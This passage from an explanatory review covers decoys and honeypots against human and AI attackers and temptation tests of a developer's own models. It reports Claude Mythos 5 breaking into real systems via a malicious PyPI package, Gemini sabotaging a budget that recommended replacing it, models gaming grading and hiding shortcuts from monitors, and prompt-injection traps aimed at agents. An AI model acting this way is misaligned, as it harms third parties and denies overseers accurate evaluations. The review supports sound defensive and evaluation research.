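A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, though some people in that group still blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist. In earlier pilot studies, just believing in deception did seem to hold attackers back, according to *The Next Wave*, a US National Security Agency review reposted by the decoy vendor Acalvio. The pilots used a working network, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think its ordinary faults gave people more to be suspicious about. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

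The main experiment has several weaknesses. The decoys doubled the number of machines, so extra targets of any kind might have drawn some attacks away from the real ones. The paper leaves out comparisons that were not significant, and with so many measures, a few would look significant by chance. Participants also had only one day and faced no punishment if caught. But the decoys were simple, and more convincing ones might have worked better. *The Moonraker Study*, a separate experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, also found that deception stopped people from completing a data theft.

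There is fairly good evidence that decoys still work when attackers know they are there, but much weaker evidence that bluffing about decoys works when there are none.

### Government trials

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran decoy trials involving 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, including 10 product trials. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that the NCSC concluded decoys can work but found a lack of measures based on outcomes. Most organisations thought decoys could be valuable, which is weaker evidence than a count of intruders caught. The NCSC also warned that badly configured decoys can miss attacks or give attackers a way in.

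Only 10% of the organisations announce that they use decoys. The experiment with red teamers suggests that more of them could safely do so, if they actually have decoys and don't reveal where they are.

The NCSC plans a much larger deployment, which could supply the missing measurements. It is aiming for at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks, 200,000 in cloud systems and two million honeytokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its first guidance on decoys in September 2026 (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*).

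### Making real machines look like decoys

If intruders avoid machines that look like decoys, a defender can protect real machines by disguising them as decoys. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick et al., 2017) describes a model by Carroll and Grosu in which the defender chooses whether to disguise each machine. The intruder sees only the machine's appearance and decides whether to attack. Economists call this a signalling game.

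Suppose a network has 90 real machines and 10 decoys. Breaking into a real machine is worth $10,000 to the intruder, while attacking a decoy costs him $40,000 because it exposes him and his tools. If *q* is the share of decoys among machines that look alike, attacking one pays only when (1 − *q*) × 10,000 is greater than *q* × 40,000, which means *q* must be below 20%.

Suppose also that 30 of the real machines are critical. A break-in costs the defender $100,000 on a critical machine and $10,000 on any other. The intruder makes one attack, knows how many machines of each kind there are, and can't tell which real machines are critical. The defender has three choices:

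- With no disguises, the intruder avoids the decoys and attacks a real machine at random. The average loss is $40,000.
- If the decoys look like real machines, all 100 look alike and 10% are decoys, so he attacks one at random. The average loss is $36,000, and the defender has a 10% chance of catching him.
- If the critical machines look like decoys, 40 machines look suspicious and 25% of them really are decoys. Attacking one would lose the intruder $2,500 on average, so he attacks one of the other 60. The loss is $10,000, but the defender has no chance of catching him.

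Disguising the critical machines is the best choice here unless catching the intruder is worth more than $260,000. It works even though the intruder knows about the disguise, because he can't tell which of the 40 suspicious machines are decoys. But 10 decoys can protect fewer than 40 real machines this way. If the defender disguised all 90 real machines, only 10% of the suspicious machines would be decoys, and the intruder would attack suspicious machines despite the risk.

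Suspicion alone can protect the whole network if more than 20% of the machines are decoys and they all look alike. That takes 23 decoys alongside the 90 real machines. But this only works if the intruder has something to lose. If hitting a decoy cost him only $100, he would keep attacking until decoys made up about 99% of the network. A worm like Code Red isn't programmed to consider that loss, so suspicion doesn't deter it.

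Recognition also weakens this protection. If the intruder spots 80% of the decoys, the defender needs 113 decoys instead of 23. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models an attacker who sometimes detects the deception. In some cases of the model, no fixed pair of strategies is stable, so at least one side has to vary its choices unpredictably.

Whether an intruder checks for decoys also depends on what the check costs. A defender who mainly wants to catch intruders would like as many decoys as possible without scaring them away, which in the example means just under 20% of the machines. But *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) shows that an intruder who is just willing to attack also has the strongest reason to check first. At 20%, attacking without a check gains him nothing on average. With a perfect check, he would attack only the real machines and gain an average of $8,000 for each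 machine he considered, so he would pay up to that much to check each one.

When 10% of the machines are decoys, the same check is worth only $4,000 to him. If the check costs $4,000, the defender has to keep decoys at or below 10% to discourage him from checking. The intruder therefore benefits from being able to check, even if he never does. Gans also shows that cheaper checking can reduce the number of alarms without reducing attacks on real systems, so a lack of alarms from decoys doesn't prove that a network is safe.

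Intruders can check for a simple honeypot with almost no effort when the check takes only one message. A honeytoken is often harder to check, because the surest way to find out whether a stolen password works is to use it, and that raises the alarm.

### Malware that avoids analysis

Like Necurs, some malicious programs check for a sandbox before they do anything else. They may look for drivers found only on virtual machines, an empty list of recent documents or a mouse that never moves. If they find such signs, they exit or do something harmless, so the analyst learns little. Some wait, because an automated analysis may last only a few minutes. Srinivasa and colleagues mention that the Hide'n Seek malware carries a list of internet addresses to avoid, including some that belong to security agencies. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

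Analysts respond by making sandboxes look used, for example by adding documents and simulating mouse movements. Defenders can also make ordinary computers look like sandboxes, using signs such as files or running programs with the names of analysis tools. Malware that checks for those signs leaves the computer alone. Registering WannaCry's web address had a similar effect.

This protection requires few resources, but it does nothing against malware that doesn't check or that looks for different signs. It can also block some legitimate software, such as certain exam programs that won't run on what looks like a virtual machine.

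If enough real computers carry fake signs of a sandbox, attackers who avoid those signs lose too many victims and have a reason to stop checking for them. Virtual machines have already become a less useful sign of a sandbox because companies run so many ordinary servers on them. When attackers drop a check, the fake signs stop protecting real computers, but analysts can again watch the malware run in their sandboxes.

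## Do decoys work against AI agents?

A decoy can reveal that a visitor is an AI agent, mislead or delay the agent, or make it stop. There is good evidence that decoys can detect agents. They can also mislead agents, but this often leaves the real target exposed. Whether a decoy can stop an agent depends largely on which model the agent uses.

Many of these traps consist of text, because a language model reads whatever a target returns and uses it to choose the next step. Some use prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Criminals use prompt injection to hijack other people's agents, and defenders can use it against criminals' agents.

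### Telling agents from people and scripts

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, ran one of the first honeypots for AI agents. Reworr and Volkov explain in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025) that they modified the Cowrie login honeypot and hid instructions in its welcome message, its files and the output of common commands. These were instructions for visitors to stop what they were doing and do something else, such as answering a question.

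Only an AI agent should be able to answer a plain-English question quickly. An ordinary attack script can't answer it, and a person needs several seconds to read the text and type. In the researchers' own trials, agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds. Speed alone would not have identified them, because the scripts that reached the honeypot were even faster, at 0.67 seconds on average.

In about three months, up to January 2025, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or about one in a million. One of the eight obeyed the planted instructions but may have been a person, because it often took more than ten seconds between commands. The test would also have missed any agent that ignored the instructions.

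Attackers now have much better tools. ARTEX, a free framework in which several AI agents attack a target together, appeared in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that criminal and espionage groups were using ARTEX by late August. Agents have probably become a much larger share of honeypot visitors since Palisade's count, but this is a guess based on the available tools, not a measurement.

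Developers also train newer models to resist planted instructions, so Palisade's test would miss more agents today. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake servers that avoid this problem by offering visitors a reward in return for information. One server offers the keys to a company's systems. To get them, a visitor must name the model it runs on and write some text with each request, such as a record of the change it wants to make. Models word these records differently, so the researchers compare the text with samples from known models. Using the stated name and the writing style together, they identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time.

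The same server can identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. For example, it can hold a request open and measure how long the harness waits before timing out. Among four harnesses, such tests identified the right one in 92% of runs. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in a recognisable style. However, the method can only pick from models the defender has samples of, so the defender needs new samples for each new model.

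A false password can also show whether a person or a model read it. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) hid special characters in a password. A text editor doesn't display these characters but a language model processes them, so the person and the model entered different versions of the password. Some of the characters worked consistently on all four models tested.

### Bait that agents take

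AI agents seem to fall for decoys more often than people do. Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models short records of computer systems, such as file listings and web traffic, and asked what they would attack. The company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports that the models chose the planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 professional attackers in an earlier study.

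When the models identified an item as a trap in their own reasoning, they still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%.

This was a questionnaire, though, and the models faced no penalty for marking a trap. In a real attack, touching a trap could end the job, and an attacker could warn the agent about that.

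Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested agents that could break in. In the first trials, a fake backup file and a fake internal service sat beside a real leak, a debugging page that revealed a working key. The agent ignored both decoys, took the real key and copied the protected records in six requests. The trials included only one run against each of two versions of the decoys, but they show that an agent with a working route, like a person who already has a password, may never touch a decoy placed elsewhere.

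He then put the bait where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a small model:

| Debugging page | Agent copied the records | Alarm cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a false key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from removing the leak, while the false key added detection. A defender can replace a leak with a false key only if they know about the leak. The agent also had directions to the page, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would find such bait on its own.

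In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent also took the bait. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it opened the debugging page, used the false key it found there and lost its access.

This could remove the main advantage of decoys, which is that most of their alarms are true. Suppose a company's own agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day with access to a false key, and try the key in 1% of those tasks. They would set off 300 false alarms in a month. If one intruder also tried the key that month, about 0.3% of the alarms would be true. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block he used.

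### Misleading an agent

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* is the most detailed study of how to mislead an agent. It describes 15 techniques, and most of them exploit language models' habits without giving the models orders. For example, a defender may falsely write in a log that the company has fixed every known flaw, so the agent stops looking for one. A defender may also display a false version number, so the agent tries to exploit a well-known flaw that the machine doesn't have.

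Other techniques waste the agent's time. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues noticed that agents tend to follow one lead to its end before trying another. They gave PentestGPT, an AI tool for testing security, a folder called "private_docs" with 250 more folders nested inside it, and in 20 trials it consistently went all the way down. They also wrote three files in a loop, each sending the reader to the next for a password. After eight rounds, PentestGPT began to invent passwords. Getting it to list more than 2,000 files made every later step 60 times slower, because the list stayed in its history.

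The researchers planted such text in 4,233 realistic files, web pages and other items, and showed them to three attack tools running on four models. The text worked between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. For misleading text, however, "worked" only meant that the false information entered the agent's notes, and an agent can record a false lead and still break in.

A second test used 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacked each one three times with ten planted texts in place and three times without them. It found a way in during 19 of the 33 runs without the texts and none of the 33 with them. The paper calls this a 100% success rate, but PentestGPT never found a way into three of the machines even without the texts. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, much weaker than the ones attackers can use now.

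The Horizon3.ai study found that decoys diverted newer models less. Decoys reduced human attackers' choices of real weaknesses by 22% but had no statistically significant effect on the models' choices. A model loses little by picking the bait if it can also pick the real weakness. PentestGPT followed one lead at a time and had limited memory, so a false lead could use up its whole attack. Misdirection probably works best on agents built that way, and attackers can avoid that design.

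Attackers can also warn their agents. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described the traps in PentestGPT's standing instructions, the traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%. But the agent then rejected 94% of harmless text as well, which would make it nearly useless. Combining several filters by majority vote gave the attacker a better compromise, with 14% of traps still working and 25% of harmless text rejected. If the agent met ten such traps and each had a separate 14% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be

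**1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%**

As with decoys that all run the same software, the real figure will be lower unless the traps are of several kinds.

Websites use a related trap against AI crawlers, the programs that copy pages to supply AI models. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, introduced AI Labyrinth in 2025. When Cloudflare detects a crawler ignoring a site's request not to be copied, it adds hidden links to a maze of AI-generated pages. The maze works as a tarpit, and it also detects crawlers, because people don't see the links and a visitor several pages deep is almost certainly a program. It doesn't stop an agent that fetches a single page to answer somebody's question, because that agent never follows the links.

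Another defence, WebCloak, disguises the structure of a page's code so that crawlers have trouble finding the content. Lee and colleagues left it out of their tests of kill switches because it hinders crawlers but doesn't stop them.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

A lure beside a real weakness protects it only while the agent prefers the lure. Roh and colleagues cite a system of this kind, AgentTrap, that reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. They took away the choice by moving each attacker to a copy of the application:

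1. Before any attack, an AI model reads the application's code and plans fake pages and false keys.
2. A router passes visitors' requests to the real application and watches for signs of an attack.
3. When a visitor uses a false key, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak point, the router treats it as an attacker.
4. The router sends that request and all the visitor's later ones to an isolated copy, which has its own false secrets.

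Roh and colleagues tried this on 40 web applications with known critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 without the defence and five with it. ARTEX broke into 20 without it and none with it, although nine of its 40 defended runs were invalid. On 20 other applications that were not used in the design, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none. The attackers had instructions to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts. Planning typically cost a little over $2 per application.

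ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real target in about half of its runs against the defence. The defence has a considerable advantage over false leads because it doesn't need to confuse the agent or make it give up. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, so its operator would have received false information.

The danger comes from requests that reach the real application before the router recognises the attacker. An attack that needs only one request can succeed if it targets a weakness the plan didn't predict. The router in the experiment could also identify which requests came from the attacker, whereas on the open internet an attacker could switch to a new address and start again as an ordinary visitor.

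### Making an agent stop

People may respond to an alarm too slowly to stop an agent. According to *Context bombs*, a newsletter from Tracebit, which sells decoys, agents took a critical action in a cloud account within 14 minutes on average. Defenders had about eight minutes to respond, far less than the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to check an alert.

The most direct way to stop an agent with a decoy is to connect the decoy to a conventional kill switch. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a login to a honeypot made the system refuse the attacker's otherwise valid key within about 0.3 seconds after the login began. A legitimate program on the same system then completed all 100 of its requests. The test was a single run on a small system, but the method does not depend on which model the attacker uses.

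Tracebit tried to make the agent stop itself by planting a decoy password record that contained a "context bomb", a short text on a subject that a model's developer or provider has blocked. Text about dangerous biology worked on the leading Western models, while Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers were stopped by text about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. When an agent read the record, the safety system stopped it and the defender received an alert.

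Tracebit's working paper, *Context Bombs* (2026), compares 152 runs in which five models attacked a simulated company account with or without the bomb. The agents gained full administrator control in 57% of runs without the bomb and 5% of runs with it. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 93% to zero. Every successful attack in an account with the bomb also set off the decoy's alarm, even though the agents had instructions to be stealthy.

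These are large effects, but Tracebit sells the decoys and now offers the bombs as an option. It didn't test a decoy without the bomb, though one extra password record would probably not have distracted the agents much. It also didn't test models with their safety training removed. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that context bombs work only on agents with guardrails and expects more attackers to run models without guardrails. An attacker who learns why an agent stopped can also restart it with a different model.

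Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of text on web pages. They gave agents harmful tasks, such as collecting people's private details, and put the text on the second page each agent visited. One version was a direct command to stop. Another, called AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate. A third was a legal warning that cited computer crime laws, and a fourth was a string of characters optimised by computer. They also gave agents honest tasks on pages with the same text. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were:

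| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted on reading it | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Command to stop | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

The more effective texts stopped nearly every agent, so a shop that put one on every page would also block its customers' shopping agents. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to pages where an agent could do serious harm, such as payment or bulk download pages.

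The figures for harmful runs may overstate how well the texts work, because GPT-5.2 abandoned 62% of the harmful tasks even without a text. Grok-4.3 is a better test, since it abandoned only 7% without a text, and AutoGuard halted it in 71% of runs. Across all the models and set-ups, AutoGuard stopped an average of 47% of the runs that reached it. These results apply only when the agent reads the text, and many real agents would never open that page or would drop the text when processing it.

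Schneier's objection applies fully to the legal warning, which halted a model without safety training in only 0.2% of runs. But the direct command halted the same model in 36% of runs and AutoGuard halted it in 39%, so removing a model's safety training evidently doesn't remove its tendency to follow instructions.

### Honeypots run by language models

Language models can also serve as decoys. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), a honeypot should be realistic without being risky to run, but older designs sacrificed one goal for the other. A model can invent a plausible reply to almost any command without giving the intruder a real computer to misuse.

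The security research group Cisco Talos shows that building a decoy with a language model takes little work. Its example honeypot accepts a weak password and passes each command to ChatGPT, which is instructed to reply like a junior programmer's computer. Changing a few sentences of the instructions makes it imitate a smart fridge that keeps records of its milk. Talos argues that AI attackers are easy to deceive because they favour speed over stealth and lack awareness, but it reports no measurements.

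In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate 16 web applications and had AI hacking agents attack them. Each agent had a specific goal, such as deleting a database table or changing an administrator's password, so that the researchers could check whether it had succeeded on a real system. The researchers told the agents that they might be facing a honeypot and let them leave if they judged that they were.

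As controls, the agents also attacked real versions of the applications, some vulnerable and some secure, to show that they could break in and didn't call everything a honeypot. They broke into between 59% and 99% of the vulnerable ones. The honeypots were also tested on whether they answered ordinary requests correctly, and passed between 71% and 98% of these tests, depending on the model.

Agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-run honeypots and 30.7 to simple honeypots with fixed rules. They recognised the model-run ones about 24% of the time and the simple ones far more often. On average, the attackers spent about 3.5 times as much on their models as the defenders did.

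Agents often recognised the honeypot by its slow replies. The typical delay was between three and 14 seconds, depending on the model. A faster model with stored replies cut it to 0.2 seconds, but the one agent tested against it then recognised the honeypot 79% of the time, up from 50% without the stored replies. Agents often noticed replies that contradicted earlier ones, and reusing old replies probably made the contradictions worse.

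These results support part of Talos's argument. Most agents didn't recognise a good imitation, and Tracebit's agents set off alarms even when told to be quiet. But poor imitations fail against agents too. Agents recognised Trapster, an existing AI honeypot that passes only the web address of each request to its model, 99% of the time.

The claim that agents lack awareness is weaker, because an attacker can supply much of the missing information in a few sentences. *Rouxii* (Pasquini et al., 2026) reports that an attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when it was told the signs that reveal a honeypot, compared with 19% when it wasn't. Agents are easy to deceive by default, but that is a poor basis for a lasting defence.

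Suspicion of decoys can also lead an attacking agent to pass over real targets. In Honeyval, Google's Gemini CLI agent recognised more of the honeypots than the other agents did, but it mistook real applications for honeypots at a similarly high rate.

### Traps that depend on obedience

An agent that obeys any text it reads is dangerous to its user, because a stranger could hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent forward the user's private files. Developers therefore train models to ignore such instructions, and every improvement also weakens traps that use instructions to make an agent stop or reveal itself.

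Attackers can weaken these defences without better-trained agents. When Lee and colleagues told agents in advance to ignore any instructions to halt that they found on web pages, AutoGuard's success against Grok-4.3 fell from 71% to 31%. Planted instructions can also help agents recognise a trap. When Vero and colleagues had their honeypots attempt prompt injection on visitors that seemed to be AI agents, agents recognised the honeypots 50% of the time, up from 24%, and sent them only 49 requests on average. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that adding prompt injection to their traps mostly made the traps less effective, because models noticed the manipulation.

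Context bombs depend less on obedience, since the agent stops in response to a forbidden subject rather than an order. But Tracebit often had to add prompt injection to make them work in the middle of a long attack. Better training could make the prompt injection less effective, though a provider that scans everything its model reads would still cut the agent off.

False log entries and endless folders exploit an agent's poor judgement or limited memory rather than giving it orders, so they will probably become less effective as models improve, even if nobody trains the models to resist them. Moving an attacker to a copy depends on the router recognising an attack, not on the agent obeying orders.

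An agent will also use a false key without being told to, because stolen keys are a good way into a system and it usually can't find out whether a key is real without trying it. Developers could train honest agents to use only the keys their operators give them, which would prevent false alarms like the one in Ghifiardi's trial. An attacker could give an agent the same rule, but then that agent couldn't use any real keys it found.

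## Can decoys show how a developer's own AI behaves?

Developers also set decoys for their own models. In these temptation tests, they give a model what looks like a real chance to misbehave, in a setting where it can't harm anything, and record what it does. Unlike an outside attacker caught by a decoy, the model being tested is one the developer built and plans to trust with real work.

Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, tested Google's Gemini models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. They gave the models coding tasks in software Google's safety researchers work on. In one task, the model reviewed an upgrade to a monitor that checks models like it for scheming. A model scheming to reduce oversight could have found an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The researchers planted no weaknesses,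 because the task already gave the model a chance to scheme. The model's actions could not affect the code Google runs.

An honest model has no reason to weaken the monitor, just as hospital staff have no reason to open the fake Kennedy record, so any attempt at sabotage deserves investigation. A test in which the model does nothing wrong is harder to interpret.

### What a clean result supports

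If a model behaves well in every trial, the developer still has to assume three things to conclude that it will behave well in real use: the model took the setting for real, the temptation resembled those it will meet later, and there were enough trials to reveal rare misconduct.

The number of trials is the easiest of these to check. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is

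**(1 − *p*)ⁿ**

A model that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 trials without misbehaving. A developer who sees 300 clean trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

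A 1% rate can produce many incidents in software that runs all day. If a company's agents met the same temptation 10,000 times a day, 300 clean trials would not rule out nearly 100 incidents a day.

The calculation also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the model misbehaves. Repeating a scenario then adds very little information, so the developer effectively has about 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 10%.

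Running more trials can't show how a model would respond to a temptation that nobody tested, and small differences between tests can matter a great deal. In one simulated office task, Gemini models had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing them. When Google researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. A developer who had tested only the milder version would have thought the model almost never sabotaged this kind of work.

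### Google's results

In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, Gemini models did not scheme unless the prompt pushed them towards it. When the researchers gave models a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or encouraged them to think about their own situation, the models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage. These tests are a useful control because they show that the method can catch misconduct. However, a model that picked up a hidden goal during training might be more careful than one that reads its goal in a prompt.

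In October 2026, Google reported that a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A model may leave its monitors alone and still cheat for a better score, so there is good reason to read the clean result as a finding about sabotage of monitoring, not about honesty in general.

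### Models that recognise a test

The hardest assumption to defend is that the model takes the setting for real. Developers check for "evaluation awareness", where a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, and report their findings in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks.

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did this about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. The clear cases came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, which suggests that ordinary-looking tests are more convincing. Models also rarely said they suspected a test in the Google coding tasks, and when they did, it was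 usually because of the added prompts.

But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six openly available models. Given one test prompt and one real one, a simple statistical method applied to each model's internal activity could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this internal distinction grew steadily with size across 15 models. Both results suggest that counting a model's comments about being tested will miss some recognition, though neither proves that a model acts on the distinction. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic now looks for unspoken recognition in the same way, and studies whether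 suppressing it changes what the model does.

Training can also make a model's comments less informative. Dragan and Popa describe a training run that accidentally penalised a model for the shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who penalised comments about being tested might get fewer comments from a model that still recognised tests just as often.

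Even partial recognition of tests makes a clean result much weaker evidence. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of 300 clean trials show how it behaves when it treats the setting as real, so the upper limit on its misconduct rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about three trials are informative, so the developer learns almost nothing about that behaviour.

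That calculation assumes a model behaves better when it recognises a decoy, which is not always true. Google DeepMind studied its Gemini model in three sets of contrived scenarios, including one in which the model could avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee. Overall, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly described the scenario as fake as when it did not. It behaved better when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took it for a puzzle or a role-play. In one run, it recognised the scenario as "a classic AI ethics test", then falsified the data anyway and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

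The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, so the model's view of the scenario may not have caused its behaviour. If it did, a test can overstate misconduct as well as understate it, and a developer would need to know what the model thought the test was for, not just whether it recognised that it was being tested.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target in a fictional scenario. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

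In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company would periodically install a software package that didn't yet exist. So it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to get into its owner's live database.

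Throughout, the model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. It once wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

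The researchers then restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the system was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

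The model's stated belief therefore explains less of its behavior than it seems to. When the researchers interrupted a replay and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5%. Under the rule for deciding when to stop a system, the model should give up at that probability if attacking a real company does more than 19 times as much harm as abandoning an exercise, which it plainly does. When the researchers asked why it was carrying on, the model lowered its estimate to 2% or less.

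Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the first account of three of these incidents. Anthropic thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Similarly, a model that never mentions being tested may still suspect that it is.

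The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded it was inside a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but when the researchers reran that moment, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part.

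Anthropic's routine checks did not detect any of this. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5, it said an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. That may have been accurate for the situations Anthropic had tested, but they did not include a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that had no solution within the permitted systems. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of the incidents.

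### Using simulated settings safely

Developers can't easily give up simulated settings, because nobody should test a model's hacking skills on real companies. But telling a model that nothing it does is real removes a reason for caution, which is dangerous if its actions do affect real systems. People therefore need to check for themselves that the test is isolated, and keep other controls running in case they missed something.

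Those controls shouldn't rely on the model's judgement of whether its environment is real. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents and found that the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated.

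It also helps if the model decides which systems to attack based on permission, since it then doesn't have to work out whether they are real. None of the four sets of instructions listed which systems the model could attack. In reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was an established business made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

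However, an instruction can quickly become less effective. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Like the typed messages to OpenClaw, the reminder depended on the model's cooperation, so the network has to enforce the same limits.

Models also need a working way to end a task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. After several more attempts, the model broke into someone else's system. When the researchers offered the internal research model a working exit with no penalty, in every rerun it abandoned the task within four turns of finding its target down.

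More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize, but they could also make a model more likely to mistake a real system for a test. Suppose that 99 of every 100 realistic settings a model meets are simulations, and that it sees evidence 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds that the system is real are 20 to 99, so even a model that weighed the evidence correctly would put the probability at only about 17%. This may not be what happened to Mythos 5, since Anthropic found no single cause in its training and saw no increase in biased reasoning as training went on.

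Tests inside real work avoid some of this problem, because less of the setting has to be faked. *AutoHoney* describes a system that automatically creates temptation tests in the code of working products. This approach suits tests of sabotage in ordinary programming, but tests of hacking still need a simulated network.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the company is cautious about what the lower figure means for the real world. A developer can make such a test more useful by counting any step outside the permitted systems as a failure, whether or not the model believed those systems were real.

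## Would an AI system let itself be switched off?

An operator who can kill an agent's process from outside doesn't need the agent's consent. Consent matters when the agent can affect whether the kill happens, for example because it has administrator access to the machines it runs on. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts such an agent with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. A more capable agent's goals might affect whether people can shut it down, but MuZero's don't, because it has no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it.

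Words such as "want" and "prefer" describe how an agent acts, as when people say a chess program wants to win, and imply nothing about whether it has feelings.

### Why most goals favour staying on

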